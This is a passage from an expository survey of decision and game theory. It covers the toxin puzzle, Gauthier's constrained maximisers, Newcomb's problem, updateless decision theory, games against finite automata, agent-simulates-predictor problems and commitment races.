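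The main objection is that Kavka counts only the effects of drinking as reasons to drink. You could instead compare whole plans. Intending to drink and then drinking leaves you a million dollars richer and ill for a day, which is better than not intending to drink and staying as you were. Intending to drink and then not drinking would be better still, but you can't plan to do it. If you treat the merits of the best available plan as a reason to carry out each step, you could therefore form the intention to drink.

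### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen defends this kind of reasoning, which he calls resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Strotz thought that people who expect to abandon a good plan could bind themselves or settle for a lesser one. McClennen adds that they can follow the good plan because they have adopted it. A resolute person would therefore not need constraints such as Ulysses's ropes or a bargainer's bet with a third party.

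McClennen's case for resoluteness is practical. A resolute person can keep to a plan without ropes or penalties, and can carry out plans that other people can't. He treats the toxin puzzle as a coordination problem between a person's earlier and later selves, who do better together if the later self can be relied on. A resolute person drinks the toxin and ends up richer than someone who would have refused.

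The strongest objection is that, when the afternoon comes, the resolute person has no reason to drink unless she cares about keeping to her plans. If she does care, she has an extra goal, and the case no longer shows that drinking is rational for someone without it. Kavka sets aside people who take pride in never releasing themselves from a promise. If she has no such goal, she makes herself ill for money that is already in the bank. McClennen can say that she has the money only because she is the kind of person who drinks. That explains why it is good to be such a person, but he and Parfit disagree about whether it also gives her a reason to drink.

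Philosophers haven't settled the matter. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* offers a new explanation of why an ordinary agent can't win the prize in the toxin puzzle, and names Gauthier and McClennen as the most prominent dissenters from that view. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) criticizes both men's solutions, which link rationally forming an intention with rationally acting on it.

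### Cooperating only with cooperators

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier works out when a player benefits from being disposed to keep agreements. He compares two kinds of player in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the best action given what the other does, so she defects. A constrained maximiser cooperates if she expects her partner to cooperate too, and otherwise defects. This section calls them defectors and cooperators.

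Cooperators, like the newcomers in Dekel and colleagues' model, do better than defectors if everybody can tell the two apart, and defectors do better if nobody can. Gauthier thinks real people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

Esmaeili (2021) calculates the payoffs for this case in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*. A player gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, u″ if both cooperate, u′ if neither does, and 0 if she is exploited. A share r of the population are cooperators. When two cooperators meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a cooperator meets a defector, there is a probability q that he recognises her, she fails to recognise him, and he exploits her. In all other cases, both players defect and get u′.

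A cooperator gains u″ − u′ when she and another cooperator recognise each other, and loses u′ when a defector exploits her. Her expected payoff is

u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

A defector gains 1 − u′ whenever he exploits a cooperator, so he expects

u′ + rq(1 − u′)

The cooperator does better if

rp(u″ − u′) > rq(1 − u′) + (1 − r)qu′

Dividing both sides by rq(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

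p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

The first term on the right is the ratio of the gain from cheating to the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the risk of meeting a defector, and it grows as cooperators become rarer. If u′ is 1/3, u″ is 2/3 and half the population are cooperators, the terms are 2 and 1. Cooperators must then be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to be exploited by a defector. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.1, a cooperator's expected payoff is 0.45 and a defector's is about 0.37.

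With the same payoffs, the threshold is 11 if cooperators make up a tenth of the population and about 2.1 if they make up nine tenths. Cooperators who recognise each other 80 percent of the time and are fooled by defectors 10 percent of the time therefore do worse than defectors if cooperators make up less than a seventh of the population.

Gauthier adds that a cooperator should insist on nearly fair terms. Someone known to accept any deal slightly better than no cooperation will get only such deals.

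### Problems with the calculation

The formula treats the share of cooperators as fixed. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, finds this inconsistent, because Gauthier's players take everyone else's disposition as given when they choose their own, but know when they choose an action that the others are also choosing and may respond to them. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, similarly argues that the reasoning applies only to a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers.

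If the choice of disposition is treated as a game, the best choice depends on what everyone else chooses. If everyone else is a cooperator, the second term disappears, and with the payoffs above it is best to cooperate too as long as p is more than twice q. If everyone else is a defector, a newcomer who cooperates can only lose. Both populations are therefore equilibria, as hunting stag and hunting hare are for the two hunters. Gauthier's calculation shows that universal cooperation can last, but not that rational players would choose it.

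Mintoff also points out that two cooperators might fail to cooperate even if they recognise each other perfectly. Each will cooperate if she expects the other to, so each may keep waiting for a sign that the other will. Defining a cooperator as someone who cooperates with other cooperators doesn't help, because the definition is circular. The philosopher Richmond Campbell proposed that cooperators look for some other trait in each other, such as a readiness to return cooperation when moving second. A player can have this trait whatever she expects the other to do in the simultaneous game.

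### How visible are dispositions?

Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, rejects the idea that people can reliably see each other's dispositions, which game theorists call the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy". He notes that Charles Darwin considered the idea at length and rejected it for much the same reasons. He also points out that any newspaper is full of reports of successful deceit.

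Binmore explains cooperation by repetition instead. People who deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheats, so cooperating can be in their interest even if they have no special disposition to cooperate. In laboratory Prisoner's Dilemmas, somewhat more than half of first-time players cooperate. He thinks they are following habits from everyday life, where they will meet the same people again. He reports that in experiments where players can contribute to a shared good, about 90 percent contribute nothing once they have had time to learn.

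His objection bears on p and q. Suppose a cooperator recognises another cooperator with probability a, and mistakes a defector for a cooperator with probability b. If defectors recognise cooperators as often as cooperators do, then p is a × a, q is a × b, and p/q is a/b. In the example with a threshold of 3, cooperators would have to be taken for cooperators more than three times as often as defectors are. This requires far less than complete transparency, but it is still demanding when defectors have good reason to imitate cooperators. Binmore seems likely to be right about strangers who meet once.

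Players may be able to cooperate without knowing each other's character if they can sometimes detect a particular move. *Translucent Players* (2014) models players who believe that if they switch from one action to another, the other player will notice with some probability and respond. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, Row gets 4 if only she defects, 3 if both players cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if only Column defects. She expects Column to cooperate unless he notices that she is about to defect, in which case he will defect too. If he notices with probability α, defecting gives her 4(1 − α) + α = 4 − 3α. When α is above 1/3, this is less than the 3 she gets by cooperating. She then cooperates out of ordinary self-interest, so the case doesn't raise Parfit's question.

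### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, involves a predictor that is a very good judge of dispositions. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. The predictor has already examined the agent. If it predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box, it put $1 million inside. Otherwise it left the box empty.

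Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains, so causal decision theory recommends taking both.

If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time about every kind of agent, agents who take only the opaque box get $990,000 on average, and agents who take both get $11,000. Defenders of causal decision theory reply that the predictor is rewarding people for a disposition that leads them to forgo $1,000. Parfit takes the same position on the robber, that an agent may benefit from being disposed to make an irrational choice.

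The toxin puzzle resembles Newcomb's problem, with a brain scanner in place of the predictor. Kavka's would-be millionaire thinks of Newcomb's problem himself, and hopes to find that earlier winners were the ones who drank the toxin. But the scanner detects a present intention, whereas Newcomb's predictor forecasts the act itself, so an agent who planned to take one box and then took both would usually find that the predictor had foreseen it.

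### Rewriting the rule before the prediction

Suppose that an agent following causal decision theory can change its own decision rule before the predictor examines it. The change will affect the prediction, so causal decision theory counts that effect. A rule that takes only the opaque box is worth $990,000 and the present rule is worth $11,000, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to make the change. Like Row when she throws out her steering wheel, the agent gains by giving up an option it would later want.

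Everitt and colleagues' theorem about harmless self-modification doesn't apply here, because the contents of the box depend on how the agent has modified itself.

But the agent won't adopt a rule of always taking one box. Suppose one predictor examines it at nine in the morning, it rewrites itself at noon, and another predictor examines it at three. At noon, the contents of the first predictor's box are already settled. No new rule can change them, so leaving that predictor's $1,000 behind looks like a mistake. The agent adopts a rule of taking only the opaque box if the prediction comes after noon, and both boxes if it came before. The morning predictor can foresee this, so it usually leaves its box empty. The table gives average winnings.

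| | Prediction at nine | Prediction at three |
|---|---|---|
| Agent never changes its rule | $11,000 | $11,000 |
| Agent rewrites its rule at noon | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| Agent always takes only the opaque box | $990,000 | $990,000 |

The same thing happens if the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If an engineer makes the copy after noon, both have the new rule and cooperate, because the agent could foresee at noon that its rule would determine what both do. If the engineer made the copy at nine, each rewrites itself separately. Neither can affect the other's choice, so both adopt a rule that defects, even though they will inevitably make the same choice.

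A critic of causal decision theory can object that the new rule is still wrong about every prediction made before noon, and that the cutoff is arbitrary. The boxes look the same and the predictors are equally good in both cases, and noon matters only because the agent happened to edit itself then. A defender can answer that noon should matter because the agent could influence only the later prediction.

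### Updateless choice

An updateless agent removes the dependence on noon by acting on the plan that looked best before certain information came in, even once it has that information. The programmer Wei Dai set out a decision theory of this kind in 2009. A commenter on *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* explains the idea as working out what an agent at the start of time would have committed to doing in the present situation.

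An ordinary agent that observes o updates its probabilities and picks the act a with the highest value of

Σ_w P(w | o) U(w, a)

Here w stands for a way the world might be, P for its probability and U for the payoff. An updateless agent instead picks a whole plan π, which assigns an act to every possible observation, so as to maximize

Σ_w P(w) U(w, π)

An updateless agent does whatever its plan π assigns to what it observes. Unlike a strategically ignorant agent, it can look at all the evidence and act on it, since its plan can assign one act to rain and another to sunshine. But it still gives weight to possibilities that the evidence has ruled out.

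For someone deciding alone, the two methods normally agree, because the best plan consists of the best act for each observation. They can disagree when the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another. Vladimir Nesov's example is called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after tails. An updateless agent pays when asked, because before the toss a plan to pay is worth 5,000 − 50 = $4,950 on average and a plan to refuse is worth nothing. An ordinary agent refuses, because once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100.

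An agent following causal decision theory would also commit to paying if it could do so before the toss. In effect, its rewritten rule is updateless about everything that happens after noon, while an updateless agent treats earlier events the same way. In the earlier puzzles too, a plan to drink the toxin, retaliate or keep a promise may be best in advance because others respond to it, and an updateless agent carries out the plan even when it has nothing left to gain.

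Parfit's objection about the coconut therefore also applies to updateless choice. Suppose the islander would lose 50 by being enslaved and 1,000 by dying, and he thinks at the outset that there is a 1 percent chance that the other man will have a lapse and threaten him anyway. Ignoring threats is the better plan because he loses only 10 on average, but an updateless islander who follows it lets himself be blown up if the threat comes. If he makes an exception for real threats, the other man can foresee this and will threaten him.

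The theory also has to specify which information the agent should disregard. If an agent reasons from a point when it knew very little, it may rely on poor guesses about which predictors and opponents exist. The answer may also change when the predictor has less computing power than the agent. Two updateless agents may each try to commit before the other.

### Does wanting to replace a rule count against it?

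An agent that follows causal decision theory would change its decision rule at the first opportunity if it expected to meet good predictors. This may seem to show that the rule is wrong. Gauthier originally argued this way about self-interest. According to the usual theory, people would do better if they believed his theory instead, and he concluded that his was true.

Parfit reports an objection suggested by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If the usual theory is true, then Gauthier's is false, because the two contradict each other. If the usual theory is false, its recommendation is worthless as evidence. Either way, the recommendation can't show that Gauthier's theory is true.

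A belief can also be useful without being true. Gauthier himself imagined a demon that rewards false beliefs about rationality. Parfit supposes that this demon rewards the belief that only people called Bertie who wear pink bow ties can act rationally, which would be useful to believe but still false. Parfit calls a theory "self-effacing" if it implies that everyone should believe some other theory. He denies that this makes it self-defeating, because people who change their beliefs accordingly do better by the original theory's standard.

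This seems right about whether a rule is true. Causal decision theory recommends the rewrite at noon because of its effects, as it does any other act. It would be inconsistent only if it implied that the rewrite was a mistake. The demon case also shows that no rule is safe from replacement. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* points out that for any algorithm there could be an agent that punishes exactly that algorithm. An updateless agent that expected to meet one that punishes its own algorithm would also have reason to change its rule.

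The usual reply is that such punishments are unfair because they depend on the rule an agent follows, whereas Newcomb's predictor responds only to which boxes the agent will take. In problems like Newcomb's, an agent that plans with the right probabilities from the start has no reason to replace its rule, while an agent following causal decision theory often does. The post argues in response that "the universe is often unfair", and that real predictors are unlikely to be equally good at predicting every algorithm. An agent may therefore do better by following a rule that others find easy to predict, even if another rule would do better against a perfect predictor.

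Anyone choosing a rule for an agent should care about this difference, whatever it shows about which rule is true. If the agent will meet others who can foresee its choices, the designer can expect it to keep a causal rule only until it is able to rewrite it. The designer would do better to install the replacement rule from the start, since predictors may examine the agent before it makes the change. This is a reason to build an agent that takes one box, just as the man in the house had a reason to drink the drug. Parfit could accept all of this and still maintain that, once the boxes are full or empty, the rational choice is to take both.

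## When the player with less computing power wins

In Newcomb's problem, the agent can usually only guess what the predictor has put in the opaque box. An agent with more computing power than the predictor could work out what the box contains, and may earn less as a result. Economists found a similar effect in the 1980s in games between a player who can follow any strategy and one who must use a very simple machine.

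### Playing against a simple machine

The machine is a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action for the current round, and the opponent's action then determines the next state. A machine with one state can only repeat the same action, while a machine with two can copy the opponent's previous action.

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, consider a game that two players repeat forever. One player must choose a finite automaton to play for them, and the other has no such limit. They prove that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy: learn how the automaton works, then play the best response to it. They also show that the limited player can sometimes exploit this, an effect they call "the tyranny of the weak".

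Suppose Row and Column play Chicken repeatedly and care about their average payoffs in the long run. Row has no limit on her computing power, and Column chooses the one-state machine that always goes straight. Row learns that she can't make the machine swerve, so she swerves every time. She gets 1 per round and Column gets 5, whereas both would get 3 if they always swerved. Row would like Column to fear that she will go straight for as long as his machine does, but that would give her −5 per round. Column knows that her dominant strategy is to adapt to his machine, so he is in effect the leader.

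Row gains nothing by holding out, because Column's machine makes it impossible for him to give in. If he had no limits either, she might hold out in the hope that he eventually would.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Column gets only 1 per round by always defecting, because Row's best response is to defect too. Column does better by using a four-state machine that rewards Row just enough to keep her cooperating.

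| State | Machine's action | Next state if Row cooperates | Next state if Row defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | Defect | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | Defect | 1 | 3 |

If Row always cooperates, the machine alternates between states 1 and 2. She gets 3 and 0 in turn, or 1.5 on average, and Column gets 3 and 4, or 3.5 on average. If she always defects, she gets 4 once and then 1 per round. If she defects in state 1 and then cooperates twice to return to it, she gets 4, 0 and 0, or about 1.33 on average. Her best response is therefore to cooperate every time, even though Column defects in half the rounds.

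Column needs only a limited machine to do this, and he may be as clever as Row when he chooses it.

### Learning the machine

Gilboa and Samet's theorem requires the machine to be connected, meaning that Row can get it from any state to any other. Without this condition, Row may have no dominant strategy. Suppose Column has one of two machines for Chicken, and both swerve in the first round. If Row also swerves, the first machine swerves forever and the second goes straight forever. If she goes straight, they do the reverse. Row can't tell them apart before she moves, and whatever she does, one of them will leave her with 1 per round when she could have had 5. If the machine is connected, she can undo any mistake she makes while learning, so the mistake doesn't lower her long-run average.

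In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang call a strategy "vengeful" if it punishes an early move forever. To handle these strategies, they allow a grace period and compare Row's strategy only with others that make the same moves during that period. They prove that Row then has a strategy that does best against every finite automaton, connected or not.

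Learning can take a very long time, though. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine for the Prisoner's Dilemma that defects until Row plays a particular sequence of moves, which serves as a password. After that, it cooperates for as long as she defects, which gives her 4 per round. With 21 states the password can be 20 moves long, and whatever method Row uses to search for it, some password will take her more than a million rounds to find. The theorem is about average payoffs over an endless game, so little follows from it about a game of a few thousand rounds.

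Row's advantage can also disappear if Column's machine is an ordinary computer program instead of a finite automaton. Fortnow and Whang construct a fairly fast program that repeatedly checks one of Row's past moves against the output of some possible program. When the two match, it defects for about as many rounds as the game has lasted so far. If Row follows any program, even one that needs a much better computer than Column's, this happens again and again, and her average keeps falling to 2.5 or below. She could get 4 with moves that no program could generate.

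### Zero-sum games

The limited player has no such power in a zero-sum game. Gilboa and Samet prove that, whichever machine he chooses, the unlimited player can hold him to his security level, which is the most he could guarantee himself with a fixed action, since the machines don't randomise. In matching pennies, for example, the unlimited player eventually learns to predict the machine and wins every round after that.

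Fortnow and Whang show that Row can also learn much faster in this game, in a number of rounds that grows only moderately with the size of the machine. Row wins 1 if she correctly predicts the machine's move, whether it is heads or tails. The machine therefore can't reward or punish her for her earlier moves, or make a better payoff available only after she plays a secret sequence of moves.

If the stronger player also has to use a machine, it must be enormously larger than her opponent's to give her much advantage. Suppose Column secretly picks a random sequence of 20 heads and tails and builds a 20-state machine that repeats it. There are more than a million such sequences, and a machine with far fewer states can't be prepared for most of them. The economist Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that the stronger player's advantage vanishes as the machines grow, unless the number of states in her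 machine grows exponentially with the number in her opponent's. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* describes this theorem and adds that in matching pennies, if Column's machine has n states and n is large, Row can win nearly every round once her machine has well over 2ⁿ states.

### Cooperation between limited players

Limited computing power can also help both players. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, players with unlimited computing power defect in every round. But a player who wants to cooperate until the last round and then defect has to count the rounds, so players with too little memory to count that far can sustain cooperation.

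Suppose Column always cooperates and Row's machine has fewer than 100 states. By round 100, the machine must have returned to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. If it has cooperated in every round until then, it can't defect for the first time in round 100. Row therefore can't exploit Column at the end, so Column doesn't need to defect first to protect himself.

Neyman proved in 1985 that cooperation is possible for a much wider range of machines. *Computer Science and Game Theory* states the result for payoffs like those used here, where each player gets 3 if both cooperate. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds n is large enough and both machines have between n^(1/k) and n^k states, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − 1/k per round. For k = 10, this is more than 2.9. The largest of these machines have enough states to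 count the rounds, so the equilibrium has to use up those states by requiring the players to keep track of a complicated sequence of moves.

Neyman's later version of the theorem requires only one of the players to be limited. The other can have any number of states and gains from the opponent's limit, getting nearly 3 per round instead of 1. If the number of states in both machines is exponential in the number of rounds, the limit no longer matters and both players defect throughout.

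### Refusing a faster computer

A player may prefer a worse computer even in a game that lasts only one round. In *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, Seeman (2013) imagines two people who each decide whether to factor a large number, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give it. Anyone who factors it gets 1, and anyone who leaves it to the other gets 3. If neither factors it, each loses 10.

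If both players have quantum computers that can factor the number easily, the game is a form of Chicken. In one equilibrium player 1 does the work and gets 1, in another player 2 does it, and in a mixed one each gets 1 on average. If player 1 has only an ordinary computer that can't factor the number, player 1 is like a driver who can't swerve because the steering wheel is missing. Player 2 has to do the work, and player 1 gets 3 for certain. Seeman concludes that player 1 would turn down a free quantum computer.

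Seeman gives a more familiar example, in which two students hand in a joint assignment but can't meet to share their work. They must solve its ten questions in order, and each student gets a point for every question that either one solves. For the first student, the effort of solving a question subtracts 0.1 points. For the second, it subtracts 0.1 points for each of the first seven questions but 1.1 for each one after that, so he would never go beyond the seventh. The first student therefore does all ten and ends up with 9 points, while the second does nothing and gets 10. If the second student found the last three questions as easy as the first student does, there would also be an equilibrium in which he did all the work and got 9.

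In both examples, making the weaker player more able adds worse equilibria but leaves the good one in place, so that player loses only if the players end up in a worse one. Seeman also gives an example where the loss is certain. A subsidy makes a new action dominant for one player, the opponent responds to it, and the first player's payoff falls from 3 to 0 in the only equilibrium.

Seeman proves that this can't happen in a two-player game where the payoffs always add up to the same total. If a change raises one player's payoffs in every outcome of such a game, that player's equilibrium payoff can't fall. Fortnow and Santhanam's *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (2009) analyses another factoring game in which greater ability is useful. Alice chooses a number, and Bob wins if he can factor it. Each player's payoff falls with the computing time that player uses. Under certain assumptions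 about this reduction, Bob always wins if factoring is easy on average, and otherwise there are equilibria in which Alice gets a large payoff. Bob has no reason to refuse a faster computer here, because Alice would never do the factoring for him.

### An agent that can compute its predictor's answer

The computer scientist Gary Drescher raised a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. It became known as "agent simulates predictor", and Vladimir Slepnev published a formal version in 2011. As in the original problem, the opaque box contains $1 million if the predictor expects the agent to leave behind the other box, which holds $1,000.

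1. The agent runs the predictor's program and finds out whether the opaque box is full.
2. Whatever the answer, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
3. The predictor can't carry out the agent's long computation. But it can reason in general terms that an agent of this kind will take both boxes whatever it finds.
4. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

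*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a formal model that shows where the agent's reasoning goes wrong. In the model, an updateless agent chooses by searching for proofs. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that one of its options leads to that outcome, and takes the first option for which it finds one. In Newcomb's problem, it looks first for a way to get $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000 and then nothing. In this model, it takes both boxes if it finds no proof.

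The predictor also searches for proofs. It fills the opaque box if it proves that the agent will take only that box. It leaves the box empty if it proves that the agent will take both, or if it finds no proof.

The result depends on which axioms each program uses. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and ZFC is a more powerful set of axioms for set theory. A set of axioms is sound if it proves only true statements. ZFC can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound, but Peano arithmetic can't prove the same about ZFC.

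In the successful case, the predictor searches all proofs in arithmetic, and the agent searches proofs in set theory up to some large fixed length.

1. The agent's search must end, so arithmetic can prove what the agent does by tracing its program step by step.
2. Set theory can prove that arithmetic is sound. The agent can therefore prove that it will take one box if and only if arithmetic proves that it will.
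3. The predictor fills the box when it finds such a proof, so the agent can prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000.
4. The agent finds no proof that either option leads to $1,001,000, so it moves on to $1,000,000 and takes one box.
5. The predictor can trace all this, so it fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000.

In the reversed case, the predictor searches proofs in set theory up to the fixed length, and the agent searches all proofs in arithmetic.

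1. The predictor's search must now end, so the agent can trace it and prove whether the box is full.
2. If the box is full, the agent can prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. This is the first outcome it looks for, so it takes both.
3. If the box is empty, the agent can't prove that either option leads to $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. It can prove that taking both leads to $1,000, so again it takes both.
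4. Set theory has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes in either case. The predictor finds it and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

In the reversed case, the agent can search more proofs than the predictor but can't establish that the predictor's axioms are sound. As far as it can tell, the prediction might be wrong, so one could argue that it should take both boxes. But the agent also proves that taking one box would give it nothing. This proof treats the empty box as a fixed fact, although the box is empty only because agents of this kind take both.

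The two cases differ in both computing power and axioms, so they don't show that computing power alone causes the worse result. Making the agent search fewer proofs might not help, since an agent that finds no proof takes both boxes by default. To get the million, the agent has to see that the prediction depends on what it does.

### Writing down nine

Soares and Fallenstein describe another of Slepnev's games, between a human and an updateless agent that can simulate the human perfectly. Each player writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing.

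The human has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, since it would otherwise get nothing. So she writes 9, the agent writes 1, and the better predictor gets the smaller share. Soares and Fallenstein write that it is almost as if the human had an "epistemic high ground". They find it unsatisfactory that being better at prediction can harm an agent.

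The agent is in the same position as a Copenhagen responder who has looked at the proposer's demand. The responder could visibly refuse to look, but a powerful simulator would have a harder time proving that it hasn't run a simulation.

The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the game to numbers up to 3, so the interesting choices are 1 and 2.

| | Agent writes 1 | Agent writes 2 |
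|---|---|---|
| Human writes 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Human writes 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Readers pointed out that, despite the post's title, this game is closer to Chicken than to the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player who expects the other to write 2 does best by writing 1. One added that an all-knowing God would lose at Chicken, because an opponent committed to going straight could count on God to swerve.

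This works even if the agent sometimes predicts wrongly. If it predicts correctly with probability p, writing 2 gives the human 2p on average and writing 1 gives her 1 for certain, so she should write 2 if p is above 1/2. In the larger game, if the agent writes 5 whenever it fails to foresee the 9, writing 9 gives the human 9p on average, which is more than the 5 from an even split if p is above 5/9.

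The human is the weaker predictor, although one reader objected that she correctly foresees that the agent will write 1. To foresee this, she only needs to know that the agent predicts well and will adapt to what it predicts. She couldn't work out what it would do in most other situations. The agent has to know her exact number, and that knowledge is useful to it only if it is willing to give way.

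### Deciding before calculating

The agent could instead follow a policy of writing 5 whatever it foresees. A human who knew this would also write 5. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar argument about blackmail. Suppose a researcher can release a virus that will cost him and an agent $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. An agent that decides what to do once the virus is out will pay, since $100 million is less than $150 million. If the researcher foresees that the agent would refuse, he won't release the virus.

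But the agent that wrote 1 was already updateless, so it was choosing a policy. Such an agent sets aside its observations but still uses everything it can deduce. If it can deduce that the human will write 9 whatever its policy is, its best policy is to write 1. To avoid this, the agent would have to settle on a policy before making the deduction.

One proposal is that the agent should decide early, while a weaker predictor can still follow its reasoning. In Newcomb's problem, it might choose to take one box after a moment's thought, and only then run any long computations. The predictor can check the reasoning up to that choice and fill the box. This works only if the agent sticks to its choice when it later learns that the box is full.

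The difficulty is knowing how early to decide. An agent that decides too soon may choose a bad policy because it has hardly thought about the problem, but if it decides too late, the predictor can't follow its reasoning. Any fixed cutoff looks arbitrary, and an opponent may have decided even earlier.

An agent that meets the same predictor many times may not need a special rule to take one box. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking one box costs the agent $1,000 now but is worth $1 million in the next round, so the agent gains by doing it unless it values the next round at less than a thousandth of this one. But if the predictor reads only the agent's program and ignores its past choices, the agent will find that taking both boxes always brings in an extra $1,000, and it will learn to take both.

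### When a prediction is too crude

Some predictors are so weak that an agent has no reason to change its behavior for them. For example, a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma might consist of a single instruction to defect, with a note from its programmer that it defects only because it predicts that its opponent will. The prediction may turn out to be correct, but the program would defect against anyone, so an opponent gains nothing by cooperating with it.

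The agent's choice of policy matters only if a different policy would have led to a different prediction. It would have if the predictor can follow a short argument about what the agent will do, but not if the predictor is the one-line program. Other predictors fall in between, responding to some features of an agent but not others. For example, the human who writes 9 has heard only that agents of this kind are good at predicting. If she has never heard of one that refuses a bad split, a single agent's refusal won't change her number, and the agent loses its dollar. If she had heard how such agents usually behave, a general policy of refusing could have made her write 5.

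### Who put the rock there?

The weaker player can even win without thinking at all. A reader of the forum post notes that a rock on the gas pedal can beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. The reader takes this as evidence that stupidity can be an advantage, but warns that making yourself stupid has the same problems as other ways of committing.

Others objected that the rock's advantage is that it doesn't care whether it crashes. The first reader replied that one could equally describe the rock as a player with the usual preferences but no ability to act on them. Both descriptions fit its behavior, and in both the rock wins because it can't respond to the other driver and so keeps going straight. A foolish driver who panics and swerves gains nothing from being foolish. An intelligent driver who has visibly thrown out her steering wheel does as well as the rock.

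It is also doubtful that a rock can win anything. One reader pointed out that by the same reasoning, gravity beats everyone who decides not to jump off a roof. Soares and Fallenstein raise the related question of what counts as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would be one. In the demand game, a rock with a 9 written on it has no use for the $9. Someone who finds the rock and writes 1 is dealing with an obstacle in the best way available, and nobody has outwitted them.

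If somebody wrote the number on the rock and will collect the money, that person is the real opponent. They chose the rock because they expected the other player to give way. This took some intelligence, so the example no longer shows a stupid player beating a clever one. Column does much the same thing by choosing a machine that always goes straight.

If a player always gives way to rocks, her opponents have a reason to bring them. Suppose she meets many opponents, and all of them bring a rock with a 9 on it if they expect her to write 1. She then gets $1 each time. If she always writes 5 instead, she gets $5 with each opponent who foresees this and also writes 5, and nothing with those who bring a rock anyway. Always writing 5 is better if more than a fifth of her opponents foresee it. But if a rock is there by accident, refusing to give way loses her $1 and deters nobody, so she should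 find out how it got there before she writes her number.

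## Races to commit first, and conditional commitments

Someone who puts a rock on the gas pedal wins at Chicken only if the other driver hasn't done the same. Most of the self-limitation described so far works because one player commits while the other can still adapt. When both players can commit, each wants to do it first.

Suppose that before their game of Chicken, Row and Column simultaneously decide whether to commit to going straight or to wait. A driver who waits and then sees that the other has committed will swerve. If both wait, they play the ordinary game, whose mixed equilibrium gives them 2.5 each.

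| | Column waits | Column commits |
|---|---|---|
| Row waits | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 5 |
| Row commits | 5, 1 | −5, −5 |

The race to commit is itself a game of Chicken, played before the ordinary one. It has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver commits and the other waits. In the third, each driver commits with the same probability c. Row then expects 5(1 − c) − 5c = 5 − 10c from committing and 2.5(1 − c) + c = 2.5 − 1.5c from waiting. These are equal at c = 5/17, so each driver commits about 29 percent of the time and expects 35/17, or about 2.06, which is less than the 2.5 each would expect if neither could commit. The drivers crash if both commit, or if both wait and then crash in the ordinary game. The chance of a crash is 2/17, or about 12 percent, compared with 6.25 percent when neither can commit.

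An even earlier chance to commit lowers the drivers' expected payoffs further. They face the same choice, but each now expects only 2.06 if both wait. In general, if each driver expects v when both wait, each commits with probability (5 − v)/(11 − v) and has an expected payoff of (5 + 5v)/(11 − v).

| Chances to commit before the game | Probability of committing at the earliest one | Expected payoff | Chance of a crash |
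|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.5 | 6% |
| 1 | 29% | 2.06 | 12% |
| 2 | 33% | 1.71 | 16% |
| 5 | 38% | 1.18 | 23% |
| Very many | 40% | 1 | 25% |

With very many chances, each driver's payoff approaches 1, which either could have had by always swerving.

In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) considers two players who can commit to demanding shares of a surplus, which is destroyed if their demands are incompatible. If they bargain only once, a player who commits always demands the whole surplus. If they bargain repeatedly, and each division becomes the starting point for the next, there are also equilibria in which players nearly always demand half, provided they are patient and lose little by committing.

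### Committing before thinking

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that a race also pushes players to commit before they have thought properly. He considers agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and will itself give in to any threat it believes unless it worries about its reputation. So each agent can gain a lot by committing before it learns what the other has committed to.

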